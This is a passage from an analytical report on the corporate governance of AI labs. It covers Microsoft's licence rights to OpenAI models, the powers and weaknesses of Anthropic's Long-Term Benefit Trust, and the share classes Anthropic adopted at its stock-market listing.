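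Microsoft would have a strong reason to pursue these claims. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft could also sue as a stockholder, since its stake is far above the 2% minimum. However, the mission-only rule would give OpenAI Group's directors a good defence if they had halted on safety grounds. Microsoft's contract claims would be the greater threat, because the rule does not excuse the company from paying its bills.

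A lawsuit over money would probably not stop the halt. Microsoft might have quicker ways to apply pressure, such as suspending cloud services if OpenAI stopped paying. The summaries do not describe the remedies or when either side can end the contract. OpenAI is less exposed to such pressure than it was in 2023 because it now spreads its computing across several suppliers. It signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business within a week of the reorganisation.

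### What Microsoft could keep using

If OpenAI stopped its own work, Microsoft could still run, adapt and sell OpenAI's existing models through 2032, unless OpenAI has a right to end the licence early. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's longer-lasting rights include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning the models.

Microsoft may have rights to models that OpenAI never releases. The companies define research rights to include models intended only for internal use or research, and Microsoft keeps those rights through 2030 unless the panel verifies AGI first. The Foundation's safety committee could block the release of a dangerous model, but it is not publicly known whether the committee could also stop Microsoft from obtaining a copy. The guardrails in the October terms apply to models built after AGI, and the companies have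 not explained what those guardrails are or who decides whether they are adequate.

Microsoft can also build on the OpenAI technology it has. The companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that the contract had previously restricted this. Until AGI, Microsoft must respect limits on computing if it uses OpenAI's technology for this purpose, but the companies set those limits well above the scale of the leading models of the time. By June 2026, Microsoft was already offering its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026).

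This makes it less useful for OpenAI's board to halt work on AGI. Until October 2025, a halt would probably have held Microsoft back too. Now it would leave Microsoft, a well-funded competitor, with OpenAI's models and perhaps its research methods.

### Helping, buying or excluding a rival

The April 2026 amendment made it much easier for OpenAI to assist a rival. While Microsoft's licence was exclusive, OpenAI would probably have breached it by licensing its models to a competitor. Microsoft could have asked a court for an injunction to stop the transfer. Courts grant such injunctions more readily than orders forcing a company to do research. The licence is now non-exclusive, and nothing in the published terms prevents OpenAI from granting a similar one to Anthropic or Google.

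Under Delaware law, the company that survives a merger takes on the duties of the one that disappears, so a rival that absorbed OpenAI Group would inherit its contract with Microsoft, including the licence, the revenue share and the Azure commitment. Many commercial contracts let one side object or leave when the other changes owners, but it is not known whether this one does. Microsoft would also vote on most mergers as a stockholder, though its stake alone could not block one that needed only a simple majority.

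If "OpenAI IP" includes whatever OpenAI acquires, a merger might also give Microsoft rights to the rival's models. Press reports partly blamed concern about such rights for the collapse of OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up, in 2025. A competitor such as Google might refuse a merger for this reason, even if both boards otherwise wanted it.

Microsoft's licence also lets it resell OpenAI's models through Azure, so a rival that OpenAI had refused to supply might still buy access there. OpenAI would need Microsoft's cooperation to block the sale, and an agreement between them to do so would carry more antitrust risk than a refusal by OpenAI alone.

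ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft over its old cloud exclusivity, alleging that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's computers. A federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

If OpenAI used Azure to unlawfully disrupt a rival, Microsoft could probably suspend the accounts involved without a court order, because cloud providers' standard terms forbid using their servers for attacks. But Microsoft would have to notice the attack first, and OpenAI could run it from another provider's servers instead.

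## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose most of the directors of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The trustees are a small group of people who own no Anthropic shares. The Trust also removes directors and advises the company, but does not manage it. It cannot order the board to halt a training run, and it has no known veto over a merger or the release of a model. Its formal powers are therefore weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's. However, none of the trustees sits on Anthropic's board, while nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

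### Why Anthropic created the Trust

Normally, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that this leaves out people who bear the risks of AI but have no contract with the company. A customer can demand a better price or a safer product, but a member of the public who might be harmed by an AI-assisted attack has no such leverage. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider that person's interests, but the person has no way to make them do so.

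Anthropic created the Trust as a stockholder with a different purpose from ordinary stockholders. It expected the Trust to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. For example, the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reasons to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if this meant a competitor released a model first.

An earlier version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time before then to have lawyers look for weaknesses and to redesign it. The Trust replaced the committee when Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in May 2023.

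### The purpose trust and its stock

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, in which trustees use property to achieve a stated aim. The property is Anthropic's Class T stock, and the aim, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it.

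Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, write that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who thought Anthropic should give away everything it owned would have to explain how this balanced profit, mission and those interests. OpenAI Group's directors, by contrast, must disregard profit on safety and security issues.

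An additional trustee, a Delaware trust institution, does administrative work that keeps the Trust subject to Delaware's law and courts. This trustee has no part in choosing directors.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove the "Class T directors", but no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one without changing the Trust's power, because the Trust still holds the whole class.

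### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic phased in the Trust's right to elect directors. It reasoned that a young company works better with few people to consult, and it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. The Trust could elect one of five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024.

The last step, which gave the Trust the right to a board majority, was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust gained this right two and a half years before the 2027 date.

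The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust received one of the two new seats and the common stockholders the other. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the charter, by October 2026 the Trust could elect four directors, the common stockholders two and the voting preferred stockholders one. The common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the preferred stockholders Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark Capital.

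Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain matters needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director. The Trust's directors could therefore not have approved those matters alone with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), and the 61% threshold was very likely deliberate. Anthropic kept the list of matters in an unpublished agreement. The rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, though loops thinks the preferred stockholders' director probably still has some special powers under a separate agreement with investors.

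The Trust's hold on the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which means it does not need a nominating committee of independent directors. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

### How trustees are chosen and paid

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but according to the published account, they do not have to follow them.

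Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, since trustees must regularly satisfy their peers. It also means that trustees who annoy the others can lose their seat within months, without proof of misconduct. Anthropic has no vote on renewals, but it probably influences them, because the trustees depend on it for information.

Quartz (2026) reports that the trustees own no Anthropic shares and are paid only for their time and service. They would lose no money if a halt cut the company's value in half. By contrast, OpenAI's employees had a great deal to lose in November 2023, and the OpenAI Foundation has most of its wealth in OpenAI shares.

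The Trust's structure does not remove every financial interest its trustees may have in Anthropic. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. But if trustees can move into senior jobs at the company, some may hesitate to dismiss directors whom its leaders like. A waiting period between the two roles would help, but Anthropic has not announced one.

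### Advice, information and advance notice

The Trust's advisory role is mostly informal. One exception is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for matching safety measures to the abilities of its models. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, which introduced the rules in 2023, said that the board would have to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. The board can therefore weaken the policy over the trustees' objection, but only after consulting them.

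To help them give useful advice, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. This right is broad, but the trustees have to know what to ask for. Anthropic can also refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit.

The charter partly solves that problem by requiring Anthropic to tell the Trust about certain actions in advance. These include a transfer of shares that carry at least half of the total voting power, which requires five calendar days' notice, and a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic could therefore have to notify the Trust before giving a rival a copy of its best model, but probably not before halting research.

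The Trust's right to notice does not let it veto a decision. To block one, the trustees would have to act through the board, and five days' notice gives them little time. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, which is true only in this indirect sense.

If the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to transfer a model they considered dangerous, they could immediately ask for the safety tests and the contract, and press the directors to reconsider. The Trust's four directors could vote the plan down if they agreed with the trustees. If any disagreed, the trustees could remove them, elect replacements and have the new majority call a board meeting before the transfer. However, the replacements, like any directors, could not simply promise to vote as the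 trustees wished.

This might work if the trustees had candidates ready and could act by signing a written consent, but it would be very hard if they still had to search for candidates. They would also have to judge a technical question in days, using information mostly from the company.

The threshold for share transfers, 50% of the votes, leaves another gap because a buyer could acquire a large and influential stake before the Trust had any right to a warning, though the buyer could not use the shares to remove the Trust's directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies, suggests that 2% would be a better threshold, but its author was unsure how much trouble that would cause Anthropic.

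### The original override rules

Anthropic did not want to make an experiment permanent, so it gave stockholders a way to change the Trust. Morley and colleagues describe three routes:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees and directors of their own choosing could have rewritten the rules between them.
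- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Most of the argument was about the third route. Anthropic first said only that the supermajorities were "sufficiently large" and would grow over time. AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and published the figures. Stockholders could meet the "Transfer Approval Threshold" by winning either three separate votes or one combined vote.

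| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Three separate votes:** founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or one combined vote:** all stock with general voting rights, except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

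The thresholds rose one year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority. Non-voting preferred stock did not count in either method.

A hypothetical example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the founders have 20% of the general votes, Series A investors 10%, other preferred investors 50%, and employees and other common stockholders the remaining 20%. Before November 2025, just over half of the votes in each of the first three groups would have been enough, or just over 40% of all the votes. From November 2025, the three groups would need to supply 57.5%.

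In this example, the founders' position also becomes much stronger. Under the old combined vote, everyone else could have overridden them, because the others' 80% exceeds the required 75%. Under the new vote, the others would need 85%, so the founders could protect the Trust by voting together. They could also abandon it, but only with the support of many investors.

The charter also required at least 75% of the board to agree to any amendment of the provisions on Class T stock. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three. If the same rule carried over to the board of seven, six directors would have to agree, including at least three of the Trust's four.

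In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described new share classes that would let its founders and employees together override the Trust. The shares would be issued around the time of its stock-market listing.

### Was the Trust powerless?

Before the charter came out, AI Lab Watch suspected that the Trust might be powerless. If a few profit-minded investors could reach the supermajority, they could strip the trustees of their rights as soon as the trustees did something unwelcome. The threat alone might be enough, because trustees who knew about it would avoid provoking the investors. AI Lab Watch also took Anthropic's secrecy as a bad sign, because publishing a percentage would do the company little harm unless the percentage was embarrassing.

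The charter answered some of this. The author called the thresholds in force before November 2025 "pretty low" and could not assess the later ones without knowing who held which shares. But the author found the requirement for 75% of the board reassuring, because it would protect the Trust from hostile charter amendments once the Trust had elected a majority. After further research on Anthropic's investors, the author tentatively judged the threshold "super reasonable".

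Two and a half years later, loops read the amended charter and found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only with the Trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the Trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement.

The readings are mostly compatible. By 2026 the charter protected the Trust's right to elect directors quite well, and the remaining danger lay in the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement, the charter and the other main contracts all used the same amendment process, including the stockholders' supermajority. If so, stockholders who could not get a charter amendment past the board might still have been able to rewrite the trust agreement, for example to change who the trustees were while leaving the powers of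 the Trust's share unchanged.

The charter also refers to an unpublished voting agreement that the Trust can enter, and loops suggests that it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Such agreements are common, though, and often only record which group fills which seat. Still, Anthropic was asking the public to trust a body whose rules it had not published. Bilanz's article described those rules as still undisclosed on October 22, 2026, four days before the company filed its prospectus.

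The claim that the Trust was powerless was too strong even in 2024, because the three separate votes required support from both the founders and the investors. Still, it fairly described one possibility, which Anthropic could have ruled out by publishing the agreement.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue its trustees, so someone else needs that power. Delaware law lets the trust agreement specify who can enforce the trust. Anthropic's agreement gives this power to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not give the required percentage or period.

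AI Lab Watch initially raised the concern that this clause would let investors control the Trust. An independent person then explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. This seems right. A stockholder has no claim merely because they dislike a director the Trust elected. A claim would require more serious conduct, such as a trustee selling a vote or trustees openly refusing to consider stockholders' interests at all.

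Most of the people who can sue Anthropic's trustees have money in the company, and they are more likely to complain that the trustees care too little about profit than too little about safety. The public and employees cannot sue. If Anthropic had used a charitable trust, a state attorney general could normally have enforced it, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California can with OpenAI's nonprofit.

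The company is unlikely to sue the trustees while the Trust elects most of its board, because those directors would have to approve a suit against the people who can dismiss them. A group of large investors is a more plausible plaintiff. In theory, investors who cared about the mission could also sue if the trustees neglected it, for example by leaving board seats empty for years.

The Trust's ability to sue is limited too. It holds one Class T share with no economic value, which is far below the minimum stake required to sue over the directors' balancing duty. The Trust could presumably sue if Anthropic failed to give it notice, since the right to notice belongs to its own class of stock. But if Anthropic's directors just made a bad decision, the Trust's remedy would be to replace them.

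### Appointments to the board

The Trust has been slow to use its main power. It was due to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. Neither Anthropic nor the Trust explained the delay.

The Trust gained a second seat in July 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops infers by elimination that the Trust did. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April.

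By that count, the Trust's appointees first held a majority about seventeen months after the Trust became entitled to one. They lost it little more than a month later, when Kreps resigned on May 22, 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The Trust still had not replaced him in early October.

The empty seat mattered because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Of the six directors in office, the Trust had elected three and the other stockholders three, so Amodei could have decided the matter if the two groups had disagreed. By leaving the seat empty, the Trust had in effect given up its majority, though it could have regained it at any time by electing someone.

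There may be good reasons for such gaps, since few people are qualified to oversee a company this valuable and many of those who are have conflicts of interest. But the delays cast doubt on whether the trustees could find new directors within a five-day notice period. They would be better prepared if they kept a list of people who had agreed to serve at short notice.

The directors the Trust has elected have important roles. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting the others, so nobody outside the company knows how they would behave in a serious dispute.

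### Changes of trustees

The Trust has also had trouble keeping all five of its own seats filled, and it has not had five trustees since December 2023.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
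| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
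| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard University | Since October 2026 |

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs's appointment left one seat empty. The Trust had only three members for more than a year after Christiano left, and again for parts of 2026. If it decides by simple majority, which Anthropic has not confirmed, two trustees could have chosen most of Anthropic's board during those periods.

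### Whether the trustees know enough about AI safety

The first trustees included Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Matheny, who had worked on risks from advanced technology for years. The four trustees in office at the end of October 2026 came from global health, foreign policy, economics and astrophysics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

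Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The worry is that the trustees might miss safety problems. Experienced leaders can tell whether a chief executive is hiding something or a committee is failing to meet, but they may be less able to tell whether a safety test was too easy or whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

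Anthropic replies that the Trust needs a wider range of knowledge. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) said that the Trust's membership reflected "a recognition that transformative AI will affect more than technology or business", and pointed to global health and international security. It had similarly cited the growing overlap between AI and national security as a reason for choosing Fontaine. Stubbs has scientific training and has advised the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists.

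The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes judgement about people more than skill in machine learning. Two of the five original trustees ran global health organisations, so the group was not a panel of AI researchers. A trustee who understands governments might be especially useful if the board were considering a deal with a rival or a joint halt.

But the reply only justifies including other experts on the Trust, not leaving it without a specialist in AI safety. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The trustees can ask the company for technical help, but they would most need independent advice when they doubted what the company was telling them, and they could have used an empty seat on the Trust to get it.

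## Anthropic's founder and employee shares after its stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The buyers got a financial claim on the company but very little say in how it is run.

As part of the listing, Anthropic issued one special share to the Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. That share carries a majority of the general stockholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to choose four of the seven directors, so neither the founders nor the trustees can fill the whole board alone. But employees now have their own class of voting shares, and the founders can overrule the Trust if enough employees join them.

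### The five share classes

| Anthropic's class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote a share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| Class F (one share) | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
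| Class T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing four directors | None |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers most stockholder decisions, including mergers, the election of three directors and proposals from other stockholders. Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

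The Class F share's votes rise with the number of Class A shares. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, it would carry about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic then issued 2 billion more, it would carry about 12.05 billion. Issuing stock therefore never reduces the founders' percentage of the votes. Their percentage also stays the same when a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer and the shares become Class A. The buyer's new votes reduce only the other Class A holders' percentage.

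Without this share, the founders would hold a minority of the votes. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company and hold perhaps 15% of the Class A votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

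### How seven founders cast one vote

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the Founder LLC as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. They decide by majority how to use the Class F share, so four of them can cast its entire 50.1% vote even if the other three object.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A shares. For example, if Class A holders favour a merger by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion, and the merger gets 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other stockholders, and this is the main situation in which a public vote could matter. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six can, so the rule may become more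 important once a founder leaves.

The founders' own Class A shares presumably count towards that split. Dario Amodei would have the most influence on it, because two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story about a draft of the filing. But Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. Four founders who had each done so would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic and could still outvote every other Class A holder.

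The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to Reuters, founders' successors also count toward the three under the draft. If the final version keeps that rule, the LLC could last well beyond the founders' careers.

### Who elects which directors

The founders' 50.1% majority lets them fill the three seats in the general vote on their own, and the Trust has no vote on those seats. The founders can't vote on the Trust's four seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three generally elected seats, and Daniela also chairs the board. The September draft left the third director's name blank.

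Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the new charter requires an additional approval for one of the Trust's seats, but does not name the approver. If that approval must come from the founders or their directors, the Trust can fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders. A refusal could leave the seat empty and the other six directors split 3–3. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so an empty seat would favour the founders if that rule survived.

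If the approval belongs to someone independent of the founders, or is limited to checking a candidate's qualifications, the condition is much less worrying.

With all four seats filled, the Trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors on anything that needs a simple majority. If that includes dismissing the chief executive, they could remove Dario Amodei from that job by four votes to three. He would stay on the board, because only the general vote, which the founders control, could take away his seat.

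Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they hold the Class F share, and that the Trust will run it afterwards. This understates what a determined Trust could do now, but it fairly describes what is likely while the trustees and founders get along, since the founders are also senior managers and the Trust has no role in daily management.

### What employees' shares are for

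Anthropic's Class E shares have no financial value, so employees need other stock to profit from the company's growth. Popular AI describes the shares as carrying a vote on "specified protections". The shares give employees no general right to vote on a product, a merger or a halt in training. The most important vote for control of the company is on overruling the Trust.

An employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E shares. This keeps a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it won't do much to stop people leaving, because the shares are worth nothing. Even without using their Class E votes, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

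The founders are excluded from this class, so they cannot make up both halves of the coalition that can overrule the Trust. But they manage the employees, so staff voting on a founder's proposal would be responding to someone who influences their pay and promotion.

### Overruling the Trust

The version of the charter reviewed before the listing gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. The founders and employees can now override it together, but neither group can do so alone. The public's Class A shares are not part of this process.

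It is unclear from published accounts of the filing how large an employee majority the founders need. The older thresholds of 75% and 85% are a poor guide because they applied to investors and founders' stock under rules Anthropic has since replaced. It is also unclear whether the two groups can cancel a single decision, such as the choice of a director, or would have to change the Trust's rules or trustees. A power to cancel single decisions would be easier to use in a crisis, but changing the rules would do more lasting damage to the Trust.

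Even a very high threshold might not protect the Trust in a crisis. Over 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023. If Anthropic's employees were as united behind their founders, they could probably meet any threshold Anthropic is likely to have set. The new rules give a legal vote to the same kind of coalition of executives and staff that defeated OpenAI's board.

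There is a reasonable argument for an override. The trustees choose their own successors, and at the time of the filing there were only four, so three people could have controlled the Trust's decisions. If they became careless or came under an outsider's influence, somebody would need a way to stop them. Founders and employees know the company and probably care more about its mission than the average stockholder does. But both groups also own a lot of Anthropic stock, and the Trust is meant for situations where money and the mission conflict.

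Unless it is overridden, the Trust can refuse to elect a candidate the founders want or to remove a director they dislike. Delaware law also gives it some protection, because a class of stock normally gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. As the only holder of Class T stock, the Trust could vote against such an amendment. That vote would not protect the Trust if the founders and employees could replace the trustees first.

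Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust something close to a veto. As Sharma describes the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger from other companies' systems, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees can therefore refuse to accept that claim as a reason to proceed. This right comes from a company policy rather than the charter, so it is probably easier to remove than the Trust's right to elect directors.

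### A worked dispute over a director

Suppose Anthropic's board is considering whether to halt training and help a safer rival. One of the Trust's four directors opposes the plan, and her vote would defeat it 4–3. Three of the four trustees want to replace her, while five of the seven founders want her to stay. Assume the trustees decide by majority, as they do when they appoint new trustees.

1. The trustees vote 3–1 to remove the director and elect someone else. The Trust casts its single Class T share, which is the only vote that counts for this seat.
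2. The founders vote 5–2 against the change, but their 50.1% of the general vote is irrelevant here. The new director takes the seat.
3. The new director supports the plan after considering it, and the board approves the halt by 4–3.
4. The founders ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. Suppose employees have 5,000 Class E votes and the rule requires two-thirds of them, or 3,334. With 3,000 votes in favour, the Trust's choice stands. With 3,500, the founders win.

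The vote counts and the two-thirds threshold in the last step are invented. If the director had held the seat that requires additional approval, the dispute might have ended earlier. The Trust could perhaps have removed her, but without approval for a successor, the board would have had six members and could have tied.

The override would be much better at ending a halt than at undoing a decision to help a rival. A board that has voted to halt can stop a training run the same day and restart it a month later, but it cannot take back a model it has already given to a rival.

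The founders have an easier time when they want change themselves, because four of them can replace any of the three general directors and the trustees cannot object. The founders can therefore install loyal directors, but not a majority of the board.

### When the founders' share ends

KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. With seven directors, only two or three seats would come up for election each year. Large American companies have mostly moved away from such staggered boards, because annual elections make directors more responsive to stockholders.

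The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust would normally still choose four directors. A hostile buyer who had acquired most of the Class A shares could compete only for the other three seats. If one of those seats came up for election each year, winning all three would take three annual meetings, and the buyer would still hold only a minority of board seats.

The staggered terms would matter more if the Trust had also lost its share. Stockholders could then elect all seven directors, but a buyer would need to win elections at two annual meetings to get a majority, and could not normally remove the other directors without cause.

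According to KSL's report, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock. But that person could appoint directors with a very different idea of what benefits humanity, which limits the protection these provisions offer.

### What public stockholders can still do

Public stockholders can vote, but the founders can defeat them whenever a majority of founders agrees. The founders' Class F share would not count in a separate vote of the Class A shares, though any Class A shares they hold would. Delaware law generally requires such a vote when a charter amendment would harm that class's own rights.

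Stockholders can also ask to see company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The 2025 Delaware statute that relaxed the review of deals with controlling stockholders also narrowed this right. Stockholders are now mostly limited to formal documents, including board minutes and the papers given to directors, and must describe what they want with reasonable precision. A stockholder might obtain the minutes of the meeting that approved a halt, but would find it harder to get the chief executive's messages about it.

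The listing greatly reduced the stake needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty, to $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Stockholders can also bring derivative suits over other breaches, such as a director's disloyalty or a deal that unfairly enriches the founders. Delaware courts would probably treat the Founder LLC as a controlling stockholder and examine such a deal more closely. A suit over an honest decision to slow down would face the strong protections for directors that Cook applied in the MPower case.

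Enforcing the trust agreement is far harder. To sue, according to Sharma, an outside investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, so there are at most about 11 billion Class A shares. Ten per cent of that would be about 1.1 billion shares, nearly as many as in the public offering.

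Anthropic, the voting trustees and the Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement separately. If the trustees broke its rules, the founders could sue them immediately, but investors who first bought shares in the offering could not qualify to sue before November 2027.

Federal securities law gives public investors their most useful new claim, because it depends on what Anthropic told them rather than on how many votes they have. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration statement, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose the statement misdescribed who could stop a model's release, and the shares fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out. The claim could be worth up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion if it covered every share in the offering.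 Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

If the board secretly decided to stop training and executives kept telling investors that the next model was on schedule, people who bought shares could sue for fraud. They would have to prove that the executives knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Directors planning a drastic step would therefore need to be careful about what they said before announcing it, and secrecy would be harder than when Anthropic was private. Stopping training would not by itself be a false statement, and Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its unusual governance might cost investors money, even in the long run.

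A company's charter or bylaws can require stockholders to bring internal disputes in Delaware and section 11 claims in federal court, but such clauses do not stop them from suing. Delaware does not allow either document to make stockholders who lose an internal dispute pay the company's legal costs. These suits would be unlikely to reverse a halt quickly, and a securities suit would seek money rather than a change of policy.

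### Protection from the market, and from everyone else

The best argument for the founders' votes is that they let the company turn down money. A takeover bidder like the one in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift could buy every Class A share sold to the public and still need the founders' agreement to elect a single director. Executives can therefore delay a product without fearing that a lower share price will lead to a takeover.

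Anthropic has already turned down some revenue. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at cybersecurity, and chose not to develop image and video generators, partly to save computing power for research and safety. But it did both before the founders had extra votes, and focusing on fewer products can also be good business.

Investors do not seem to have suffered from similar arrangements elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

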